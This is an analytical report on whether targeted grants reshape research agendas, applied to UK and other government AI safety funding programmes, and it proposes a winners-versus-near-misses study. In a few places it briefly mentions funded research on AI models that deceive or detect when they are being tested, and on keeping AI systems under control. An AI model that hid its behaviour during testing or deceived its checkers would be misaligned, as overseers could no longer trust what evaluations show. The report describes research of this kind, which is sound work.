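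Myers also checked whether winning changed what people published. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more papers than the losers, and the winners' papers were closer to the aims of the call. The money therefore did redirect research, but both effects faded after four to five years.

### Whether the money is what moves people

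Studies in other countries differ on how much targeted grants redirect researchers, partly because they compare grant winners with different groups.

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions*, studied 10,475 British scientists who had won either thematic grants, for which the funder set the aims, or grants for projects the scientists had proposed. The thematic grantees changed their focus more, but both groups tended to move back toward their old interests after their grants ended. Thematic funding didn't make individual scientists' research more diverse, which suggests that they replaced some of their own topics with the funder's.

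*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists funded by the US Department of Energy or the NSF with similar scientists outside the grant programmes. The funded scientists' research moved closer to the grant's topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA that explicitly tries to bring new people into the field, and smaller for the NSF's general calls. This suggests that funders can design programmes to redirect researchers.

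However, neither comparison shows what would have happened to the same people if they had applied and lost. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science*, did track rejected applicants to targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, along with winners and comparable scientists in the same fields who hadn't applied. An earlier version, *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (2023), covers 21 calls issued between 2011 and 2018.

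They distinguished a funding effect from an application effect. A funding effect would appear only in winners, because only they receive the money and the obligations that come with it. An application effect would appear in everyone who wrote a proposal, since writing one can give researchers new ideas and collaborators, and those who lose may find other money or carry out a cheaper version of the project.

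Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that similarity to the call rises from 20 to 30 points among both winners and rejected applicants, and from 20 to 24 among scientists who never applied. Applicants have moved 6 points further than non-applicants, but winning has added nothing. In the Swedish data, applicants also moved toward the call more than non-applicants did, and there was no significant difference between winners and rejected applicants.

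If that result is right, a comparison of grantees with people who never applied, like the one in American energy research, could attribute to the grant a shift that would have happened without it. A call for proposals would also influence more researchers than it funds. If a programme funded 20 of 200 applicants and all 200 shifted their topics equally, 180 researchers would have shifted without receiving a grant.

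But applicants may already have been moving toward the funded topic. Scientists who have become interested in a topic are more likely to apply for money to study it, and matching on past papers can't account for an interest they haven't yet published on. Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that they haven't fully separated the scheme's effect from selection.

The Swedish result also conflicts with Myers's finding that American winners changed topics more than equally good losers. This may be because rejected Swedish applicants found it easier than American ones to fund the same work elsewhere, though nobody seems to have tested this. For now, the effect of winning is less certain than the difference between applicants and non-applicants.

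*Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes*, from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), found even less change in researchers' topics in Norway and Switzerland. It reports no clear evidence that targeted grants led to larger or more abrupt changes than open grants did. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant did have a more distinctive focus, but the researchers' wider output changed only gradually. A conference abstract on the same research, *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*, describes data on more than 10,000 targeted grants and 80,000 others, including some from a Danish foundation.

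Grant-linked papers differ from a lab's other work, so anyone who judged the lab only by papers whose acknowledgments list the funder could conclude that the whole lab had changed direction when only part of it had.

### How selection can change a whole field

*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) suggests that researchers' work may have less impact when targeted money draws them away from familiar areas. It supports an earlier conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund people who already work on it. A funder that follows this advice may get better research, but its grantees' work will have been similar before they received the grants.

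The opening example assumed that the rejected labs survived, so selection left the 200 applicants evenly split. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of the rejected labs close, leaving 62 theorists and 68 experimenters. If each of the 25 grantees then trains two people who set up labs using the same methods, the field will have 72 theorists and 108 experimenters. The experimenters' share will have risen from 50 to 60 per cent, although nobody has switched methods.

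Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, used the history of medicine and a formal model to analyse this sort of change. They argue that industry funding can bias a community's findings even if every researcher stays honest, provided that researchers use different methods and the system rewards merit.

A hypothetical case shows why those two conditions are enough. Ten labs test a company's products. Five use method A, which tends to make the products look safe, and five use method B, which tends to expose faults. All ten report what they find, and each publishes one paper a year. The company funds two of the method A labs, which can then publish three papers a year each. Later, two method B labs close, and universities replace them with researchers from the most productive groups, who use method A.

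| | Labs using A / B | Papers a year from A / B | A's share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the funding | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 50% |
| Company funds two A labs | 5 / 5 | 9 / 5 | 64% |
| Two B labs replaced | 7 / 3 | 11 / 3 | 79% |

These figures are invented, but they show how the company's influence depends on diverse methods and merit-based hiring. If all the labs used the same methods, the company would have no favourable lab to choose, and if universities ignored publication records, its money would have less influence on whom they hire.

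Holman and Bruner's argument is about what a community learns about a product, so applying it to research agendas takes an extra step. A ministry usually has no product to defend, but it may prefer one method because the results are easier to understand or to use in regulation, and the same process could then spread that method.

*Experimentation by industrial selection* warns that adding a funder with no stake in the result can make the problem worse unless the funding comes with further restrictions. This could happen if that funder also rewards strong publication records. In the example, it would then fund the two labs that the company had already made productive.

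This matters for AI safety because private donors funded the field before governments did. Public grants have made funding less concentrated, but if ministries choose labs by their track records, they may reinforce choices that the donors made years ago. That's conjecture, since no one has compared the programmes' review decisions with applicants' earlier funding.

### Choosing at random

A funder can draw lots to stop its preferences from shaping the mix of grantees. In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, the philosopher Shahar Avin used a computer simulation to test when this would help.

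His simulation builds on the idea of an epistemic landscape, an imaginary map of every project scientists could pursue. Similar projects are close together on the map, and the height of each point represents how significant the resulting discovery would be. In models of this kind, scientists can see only their immediate surroundings, so they tend to move uphill and may climb a small hill without ever learning about a higher one elsewhere.

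Avin added a central body that decides who gets money and must choose between exploiting known hills and exploring the rest of the map. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* describes peer review as relying entirely on expert judgement that draws on past experience. Unlike a lottery, which favours no area, peer review therefore favours the known hills.

Which funding method works better depends on the size of the landscape. On large landscapes, funding with some explicit random allocation did significantly better than peer review at producing significant discoveries.

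The reason is easier to see with numbers, again invented. Suppose the best hill covers 5 per cent of the map and no reviewer has heard of it. Peer review awards all 20 grants to known hills and misses it. If the funder instead gives 10 of the grants by lottery, and proposals come from all over the map, the chance that at least one of them falls on the unknown hill is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40 per cent. Giving all 20 by lottery raises this to 64 per cent, but then no grants go to the known hills on purpose. On a small map that researchers have mostly explored, there may be no unknown hill left to find, and the lottery just wastes money on weak projects.

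The main difficulty in applying the simulation to real funding is its assumption about where proposals come from. A lottery removes reviewers' preferences from the selection, but applicants' preferences still shape the pool of proposals. If 90 of 100 proposals concern interpretability, a draw for 20 grants will on average fund 18 interpretability projects. Labs that copy one another or take their methods for granted will have narrowed the field before the draw. A lottery might encourage people with unusual ideas to apply, but the simulation isn't evidence that it would.

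The model also treats each project as having a definite significance, but AI safety researchers with competing concepts of alignment would draw different maps.

Some funders have tried partial lotteries. *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* mentions New Zealand's seed grants for technology and the Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" grants.

Another option is baseline funding, which gives every researcher a small, steady sum. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding*, extended Avin's model to compare baseline funding with a lottery, which gives larger sums to fewer people. Baseline funding doesn't select among researchers, and its stability could encourage long-term research. But small sums would suit some methods better than others. If a ministry divided £2 million equally among 200 labs, each would get £10,000,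 which might pay for a theorist's travel but would cover little of the cost of training an AI model.

### Longer and looser support

A grant's terms can influence research even when the call for proposals names no topic. Most grants pay for a specific project, so a researcher has to predict what she'll do. A prize usually rewards past work and leaves her free to choose what to do next.

Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018), in *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, compared project grants with prizes and concluded that the growing dominance of project funding is a problem for new ideas and new ways of organising research. Laudel and Gläser (2014) studied projects funded by the European Research Council and similarly found that some research important for a field's progress is difficult to fund with ordinary project grants. If most funders insist on projects that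 applicants can plan in advance, such research will be rare whichever topics the funders prefer.

The best-known evidence on looser funding comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that gives the biomedical scientists it funds more time and fewer restrictions than the NIH does. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the charity with NIH grantees, who faced short review cycles, deliverables agreed in advance and renewal rules that penalized failure. According to a blog account, *Make better science less limits longer time* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2009), the study covered 73 life scientists who received the charity's support in 1993, 1994 or 1995, and followed their work until 2006.

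The charity chose investigators who were already well regarded, so comparing them with the average NIH grantee would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues used propensity scores, which estimate each scientist's chance of selection from their record. In a common version of this method, an NIH grantee with an 80 per cent chance of selection counts as four people, and one with a 20 per cent chance counts as a quarter of a person. This weighting makes the comparison group more like the investigators. Azoulay and colleagues also compared how each group changed over time, which removes any fixed difference in ability.

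After these adjustments, the investigators still produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished NIH grantees. Their research also changed direction in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry.

Selection may still explain part of the result, because a committee that meets candidates can spot plans and temperament that their records don't show. If it picked people who were about to try something new, their research would have changed anyway, and a comparison over time would overstate the effect of the charity's terms. It is also hard to separate the effects of those terms, because the investigators got more time and more freedom together.

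Even if the terms did cause the change, the study doesn't show that looser funding keeps a field diverse, because it measured novelty in individual scientists' work. If all the investigators had moved to the same new topic, each one's work would have become more novel while the group's work became more alike.

### A young field that needs computing power

Myers's prices for moving scientists to new topics are probably too high for AI safety. Biomedical scientists were expensive to move partly because they had specialised training and used equipment that often cost more than $100,000 apiece. Many AI safety researchers have only a few years of experience, and the MATS fellowship gets newcomers started on a research topic in about three months. A junior researcher who hasn't settled on an agenda has little to give up, though a mathematician who has spent ten years on the theory of agents has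 much more to lose by switching, like Myers's virologists.

The finding that redirection is temporary may also not hold for newcomers. The British and American scientists who changed back were returning to earlier interests. Someone whose first project is on a ministry's topic has no earlier interests to return to, so a first grant may set the direction of their career.

It is too early to check this. Governments became large funders of AI safety research only in 2023, so on the timetable Myers found, even the first grantees to change topic wouldn't have changed back yet. Anyone who measured their agendas in 2026 might mistake a temporary shift for a permanent one. The original topic may also no longer exist by the time the grant ends, because the field moves so fast.

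Computing power is AI safety's closest equivalent to expensive lab equipment. A funder that supplies it pays part of the cost of switching to large experiments and makes other choices less attractive. Suppose a programme offers a theory group £200,000 in cash and £300,000 in computing time. The group can spend only the cash on theorems, so 60 per cent of the award is useless to it unless it starts running experiments. A ministry could redirect theorists in this way without naming a topic. No study has tested this directly in AI safety, but scientists with company cloud credits were found to be slightly less likely to use open-weight models, which is weak evidence that the form of support can matter.

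Scarce computing power also strengthens selection. Reviewers may reasonably prefer a lab that has run large experiments before, because it is less likely to waste computing time. But labs can get that experience only if someone has already given them computing power, so early winners have an advantage in later rounds. Holman and Bruner's argument applies well here, since labs use many methods and funders reward past results.

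Avin's case for lotteries is harder to apply. AI safety resembles a large landscape, because researchers have explored little of it and disagree about which parts are most valuable. But some experiments need a minimum amount of computing power, and a funder that spreads a limited supply over many random winners may leave all of them with too little. The funder might do better to choose small theoretical and exploratory projects by lottery and use reviewers for the few large experiments.

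The Swedish comparison would be the easiest of these studies to repeat. A government programme already has a list of everyone who applied, and it could track the publications of funded and rejected applicants for several years. If both groups shifted their research toward the call's topics while similar labs that never applied did not, ministries would have reason to worry more about how they word the call and less about whom they fund.

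## What government AI safety programmes ask for and which projects they fund

The UK's Alignment Project has the records needed for such a comparison. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The project has run only one round so far. A second might have shown whether new applicants proposed work more like the projects funded in the first, but by August 2026 AISI no longer expected to run one that year.

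### What the Alignment Project asked for

Applicants had to address either how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even if they try to (which researchers call control) or how to design systems that don't try to. Neither question specified a method, so this was an open call rather than a directed programme.

UK AISI wanted variety. In UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the stated aim is to expand "the scale and diversity of ideas and approaches", and the invitation extends to people who have never considered the subject. The priority areas are arranged by discipline so that newcomers can go straight to their own. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* gives them in order from theoretical to empirical:

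- cryptography and information theory
- computational complexity
- economics, including the theory of games
- methods based on probability
- the theory of how machines learn
- tests and guarantees for systems that learn from rewards
- cognitive science
- interpretability
- the design of benchmarks
- training models further after their initial training, and eliciting what they can do

Empirical investigations come after these.

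The list covers some areas in much more detail than others, which UK AISI says mostly reflects what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. Many of the alignment questions concern debate and scalable oversight, which is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't easily check. A mathematician new to the field will probably find it easier to start from a problem that someone has already broken into parts than from one described in a single paragraph. If many newcomers choose the more detailed problems, UK AISI's past work will influence their research, even though UK AISI told them not to read the extra detail as a sign of importance.

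Applicants could also propose something that wasn't on the list. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* refers them to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research for further ideas. These are sensible places to look, but they give newcomers a second set of suggestions from organisations at the centre of the field.

### Who pays and who chooses

The project has 16 named backers. Six are public or publicly supported bodies: UK AISI, the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, the research organisation CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, and ARIA. Four are companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic), and the other six are philanthropies and investors. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the £27 million total. Amazon also offered up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition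 to safeguard AI development*.

The backers describe the benefits differently. Charlotte Deane, who heads the UK's engineering and physical sciences research council, said that coordinating with UK AISI was strengthening "the coherence of our national AI ecosystem". Mia Glaese of OpenAI, quoted by the UK government, wanted "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Coordinated funders can still pay for very different research, but someone has to decide how much overlap to allow.

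Each funder could score the full applications by its own criteria, and funders other than UK AISI's parent department could set their own grant terms. This should make the funded projects more varied, because a proposal that doesn't interest one funder may appeal to another. But all the funders chose from the same shortlist, which excluded about 87 per cent of applications. If the most unusual proposals were among those excluded, a philanthropist who favoured such work could not select them.

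The published timetable allowed one week between the application deadline and the shortlist results, which would have meant assessing more than 110 applications a day, though UK AISI may have taken longer. Reviewers had up to 500 words on the problem, another 500 on deliverables and timeline, and links to the team's five most relevant pieces of earlier work. They assessed relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.

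These criteria can conflict. Applicants had to go beyond incremental improvements, which favours unusual ideas, but they also had to promise tangible outputs and show an adequate track record. A proof that some method of supervision can never work would be original and important, but an applicant might struggle to describe it as actionable. Nobody outside the programme can tell how reviewers weighed the criteria.

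Applicants came from 42 countries, but the UK government counts winning projects in only 8. If countries are counted the same way in both figures, at least 34 had applicants but no winners. This could reflect the quality of the proposals, failed background checks or reviewers' familiarity with certain institutions. Whatever the reason, selection narrowed the group of funded labs without changing what any of them studied.

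Seven advisers help guide the project's research focus. They include Marcelo Mattar, who works on psychology and neural science, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. Two others, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the project on the AI Security Institute website for seeking provable guarantees of alignment. Another adviser, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the grants. This overlap fits the normative account, in which a small profession supplies both a funder's advisers and its grant recipients. It isn't evidence of favouritism, since UK AISI assigned the assessments to expert reviewers and a moderation board.

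### Four weeks with a research sponsor

UK AISI assigned each shortlisted team an expert, called a research sponsor, to help turn its short statement into a full application over four weeks. The teams worked on their budgets, their plans and their "theory of change", or how they expected the research to lead to safer AI. Revising the theory of change could easily alter a team's experiments, even if improving the budget did not.

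If sponsors ask all 101 teams who would use their results, many proposals could move toward the same few uses. Suppose an economist proposes to study what happens when an AI system can forget selected information. When her sponsor asks who would use the result, she suggests that a developer could erase a model's memory of earlier tests so that it can't recognise the next one, and she rewrites the project around this case. The proposal is now more useful to UK AISI, but it is also closer to the work of other labs that study whether models can detect that they are being tested.

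Sponsors could also make projects less alike. They may know what other shortlisted teams are planning, which applicants can't know, so they could warn a team that others have proposed nearly the same experiment. They might also help an outsider explain an unfamiliar method to reviewers who would otherwise reject it. Both effects are conjecture, because UK AISI hasn't published the proposals from before and after the four weeks.

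A panel independent of the sponsors made the final assessment. This kept sponsors from judging teams they had coached, but the panel may still have shared the sponsors' idea of a good project.

According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the department's standard agreement isn't open to negotiation, so applicants have to settle the content of the research before they win funding. Payment is monthly, in arrears, and depends on reports against milestones. At the end, staff check whether the team achieved all the agreed outcomes. Decoupling would be harder under these rules than with a grant that requires only a yearly narrative. UK AISI might still agree to loose milestones for theoretical work, which would give a group proving theorems much more freedom than one building software.

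### Six of the funded projects

UK AISI says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It describes three in some detail, and the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen and Stanford's management science department (*MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*) have announced three more between them.

| Team | Question | Approach |
|---|---|---|
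| LawZero | Can an AI system be safe by design? | Build a system whose parts propose and check hypotheses |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues | Which rules and incentives keep AI systems under control? | Economic theory |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Can developers predict what training will produce? | Test a new training algorithm |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Do models know when they are being tested? | Experiments on models |
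| Benjamin Van Roy | How can training produce a dangerous system? | Mathematical model |
| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy | What data do agents need to reflect people's honest preferences? | Study of data requirements |

LawZero's system, Scientist AI, tracks the sources of its information so that it can separate facts from opinions and pick up fewer undesirable behaviours from human writing. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, which should make the reasoning easier for people to inspect. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a component with few aims of its own should have less reason to deceive.

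Bergemann and Morris, economists at Yale and MIT, use mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that self-interested participants produce a good outcome. Their team will model how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs result. It will also study memory. Developers can build AI systems that forget, which gives the designer of the rules an option that an employer doesn't have with workers.

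Training can produce many different models, and developers can't easily predict which one they will get. Silverstein and Ganguli will test an algorithm called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If this holds at a meaningful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

These six projects differ from one another far more than the work of ten groups building deception detectors would. However, they are only six of 60, and whoever publicised them probably picked striking ones. UK AISI chose its three to show the portfolio's range.

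The Tübingen project also shows why it is hard to sort the awards by priority area. The ELLIS Institute says it will advance six of the funder's areas, including training dynamics, model organisms and ways to measure alignment. Counting the project under all six would make the programme look broader than counting it only under test awareness. The announcement also closely paraphrases the call's two questions, though this may only mean that the press office drew on the call when writing it.

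The Alignment Project may make AI safety research more varied in its methods while making the labs it funds more alike in their questions. Economists who take up alignment bring methods the field lacked. But if they would otherwise have studied auctions or financial markets, they now share a broad question with LawZero and the Tübingen group. This is an inference from what the call invites, since nobody has established what these teams would have done without the money.

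### Programmes that prescribe more or less

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is far more prescriptive than the Alignment Project. It is built on one technical thesis, that researchers can obtain mathematical guarantees of safety. Such a guarantee requires a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, a precise definition of harm, and a way to check the proof. Teams can work on different pieces, but the pieces have to fit together, so a group that doubts the whole approach has little to apply for.

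At £59 million, Safeguarded AI is also more than twice the size of the Alignment Project. ARIA funds both programmes. When it joined the Alignment Project, its technical specialist Nora Ammann said she was particularly excited about partnering on mathematically rigorous assurances that would complement Safeguarded AI. A lab that works on proofs can therefore approach two British programmes, but both reflect some of ARIA's preferences.

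The Challenge Fund falls between the two. UK AISI's *Grants* describes four security challenges and states a preference for work that matches the institute's priorities, though applicants could propose other subjects. It also says the institute might use researchers' results in its own tests of AI models. Shortlisted teams typically spent two weeks with a sponsor, half as long as in the Alignment Project.

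The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is named after a type of technology, systems that learn from data, rather than a method of making them safe. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme, so a lab funded by both has fewer independent funders than its list of grants suggests.

Canada's programme runs through CIFAR, which also invited Canadian researchers to apply to Britain's Alignment Project less than a week after it launched (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Joint programmes give researchers in small countries access to more money. They may also lead labs in Toronto and London to design projects around the same list of questions, as DiMaggio and Powell's hypothesis about similar sources of support would predict.

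UK AISI's Systemic Safety Grants were the least prescriptive of these programmes. They were for research on the systems that society relies on, and one of their objectives was to bring researchers, policymakers and industry together.

| | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | 800+ | 101 (about 13%) | 60 (59% of the shortlist) |
| Systemic Safety Grants | 300+ | 82 (about 27%) | 20 (24% of the shortlist) |

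Both programmes had an overall success rate of about 7 per cent, but the Alignment Project rejected a larger share of applicants at the start. The Systemic Safety Grants also used more than 150 external reviewers, organised by two bodies within UK Research and Innovation. An expert panel then assessed the shortlist, and UK AISI made the final selection.

The AI Security Institute published the titles of all 20 winning projects. Sorting them by title gives these counts:

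| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| AI in a particular sector or workplace | 8 |
| Behaviour of AI agents | 4 |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 3 |
| Disinformation and reliable information | 2 |
| Accountability and learning from incidents | 2 |
| Theory of how AI should make hard choices | 1 |

The largest group includes projects on judges' use of AI, oversight of language models in clinics, and synthetic data for autonomous vehicles. The Simpson index for the six categories is 0.76, close to the maximum of 0.83. The institute sorts its own portfolio differently, putting agents that interact with operating systems and telecom networks under infrastructure security, while the table lists them with other research on agents.

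The institutions are less varied than the subjects. At least one of Oxford, Edinburgh and King's College London takes part in 8 of the 20 projects. It is hard to tell a project's disciplines or methods from its title. The project on judges, for example, could involve interviews, software or legal analysis.

The loose call and the many reviewers may have produced the variety among the funded projects, but the subject itself is also broad. A call for research on AI in hospitals, courts, transport and finance will attract proposals on all four. Separating the effect of the call from that of the reviewers would require comparing the 20 winning applications with the 280 or more that lost.

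### Grants for technical work and research with people

Some researchers think the programmes' main bias is toward technical work. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They argue that funding calls built around technical topics, such as those from the Alignment Project and an OpenAI grant programme, discourage researchers from proposing these studies.

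This criticism comes from the paper's discussion of its results. The paper didn't survey grant programmes or count awards, but its findings make the criticism plausible. Researchers in every discipline said they would value more research with people than they currently do. Respondents also rated how useful such methods were for studying four risks, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks. Technical researchers' preference for human methods was 0.32 points smaller than that of researchers who study AI's social side. Technical researchers also collaborated less across disciplines. If they make up most of a review panel, a study based on interviews could be less likely to get funding.

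Cost is another obstacle, and the same grant limit restricts some methods more than others. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000. Another, after losing a major grant, couldn't run a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. An Alignment Project grant could cover that study, since awards went up to £1 million. A Systemic Safety or Challenge Fund grant probably couldn't, because the limit of £200,000 is less than $300,000 at recent exchange rates.

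However, technical researchers also complained about lack of funding, and the survey found no significant difference between disciplines on this point. Bo and colleagues, who all have experience of research with people, recruited mainly through one conference and their own networks. They acknowledge that their interviewees were probably already sympathetic to such research. One interviewee who reviews grants had seen promising movement toward funding research on the social aspects of AI.

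The Alignment Project is also open to such research, because cognitive science is among its priorities. But its two questions are about what AI systems do and how to stop them. A psychologist could fit a study of whether people test an AI adviser's claims into the call, but would struggle to fit one on loneliness among chatbot users.

UK AISI has funded more of this kind of work through its Systemic Safety programme. Judging by their titles, roughly half of the programme's 20 grants concern how people or institutions deal with AI, including a project on workplaces led by Gina Neff. But all 20 grants together were worth at most £4 million, about a seventh of the Alignment Project's total. The criticism is therefore too broad if it means that UK AISI neglects the social side of AI, but it matches how spending is split between these two programmes.

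A student in the interviews described trying to "shoehorn" their own interests into a doctorate that still looked like ordinary AI research. The pressure came from a supervisor rather than a ministry. The thesis title alone would not show everything the student was studying, and a list of grants can likewise leave out part of what researchers work on.

### Why a list of awards isn't enough

Open Philanthropy had already listed Surya Ganguli, a Stanford professor, among the recipients of $15.7 million in grants for alignment research, under interpretability, before he appeared on the Alignment Project list. Public money therefore did not necessarily bring him into alignment. His new project concerns training algorithms, so his topic may have changed, or he may have been working on both all along. Silverstein and another colleague had developed the algorithm before the project's planned tests.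 The grant could have redirected Ganguli, paid for larger experiments on an existing idea, or supported work that would have gone ahead anyway.

The same doubt applies to the other 59 projects. An award list doesn't show what the winners worked on before, so it can't show whether they have become more alike. It also leaves out the rejected teams, which may have moved in the same direction.

A varied list of funded projects doesn't rule out convergence. Sixty teams from ten disciplines might start with very different agendas but gradually take up the same problems as they meet, share software and prepare to apply for more funding.

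### Comparing winners with near misses

UK AISI could learn much more by comparing the teams it funded with the 41 shortlisted teams it rejected. Both groups passed the same first round and had the same opportunity to work with sponsors. The fairest comparison would be between teams whose final panel scores fell just above and just below the funding cutoff, since chance probably decided many of those cases.

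Researchers would collect everything each team published, including papers that don't acknowledge the grant, in the three years before the call opened in July 2025 and in the years after the awards. Readers who didn't know which teams had won would then record each paper's question and method separately, using text analysis only to help with the volume.

The main measure would be how similar the teams in each group are to one another. With S for the average similarity between pairs of teams, the estimated effect of winning is

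Effect = (S_funded, after − S_funded, before) − (S_rejected, after − S_rejected, before)

The subtraction removes any trend that affects both groups. S also compares teams with each other, not just with the call, because all the winners could move a little toward the call and remain as far apart as before.

Two more groups would show which stage of the process matters. The numbers below are invented.

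| Group | Similarity before | Similarity after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded | 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.12 |
| Shortlisted but rejected | 0.20 | 0.27 | +0.07 |
| Applied but not shortlisted | 0.19 | 0.23 | +0.04 |
| Never applied | 0.18 | 0.20 | +0.02 |

Here the whole field has converged by 0.02. Applying adds 0.02 to that convergence, being shortlisted and working with a sponsor adds 0.03, and winning adds 0.05. This reading assumes that the groups would otherwise have converged by the same amount, which is doubtful for teams of very different quality. Comparing teams close to the cutoff at each stage could make it more credible.

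Researchers could test the sponsors' effect separately, without waiting for publications. UK AISI has both the short statement that each shortlisted team first submitted and the full proposal the team wrote four weeks later. If some sponsors handled several teams, researchers could check whether proposals that shared a sponsor grew more alike over those weeks than proposals that didn't. Measuring the change would account for the possibility that UK AISI gave each sponsor teams with similar topics to begin with.

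The samples are small. With 60 winners and 41 rejected teams, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations in how far teams moved toward the call, which is a fairly large effect. If the researchers kept only the 20 teams closest to the funding line on each side, the difference would have to be about 0.89. Adding the Systemic Safety Grants, with 20 winners and 62 rejected shortlisted teams, would lower the threshold for the full groups to about 0.42, but would mix two very different calls. Comparing the 60 winners in pairs gives 1,770 pairs but doesn't solve the problem, because each team appears in 59 of them.

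Rejected teams may also get money for the same project from another funder. The comparison would then understate the effect of funding, so the researchers would have to ask the teams about their other funding.

Funded teams can also influence rejected ones. The Tübingen group plans to release its benchmarks and code to other labs. If rejected teams adopt them, funded and rejected teams will become more alike, and comparing them could show no effect even though the programme had spread a common method. Tracking who uses the software would reveal some of this influence. Labs in nearby fields that have no use for the tools could serve as a further comparison group.

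The main results would take several years, because the Tübingen grant lasts two years and any drift back to old topics would appear only after it ends. But UK AISI would have to prepare now by keeping the rejected proposals, the panel's scores and a record of which sponsor helped which team. Applicants have already agreed to let the institute and its partners process the data in their forms, though a study of their later work might require broader consent.
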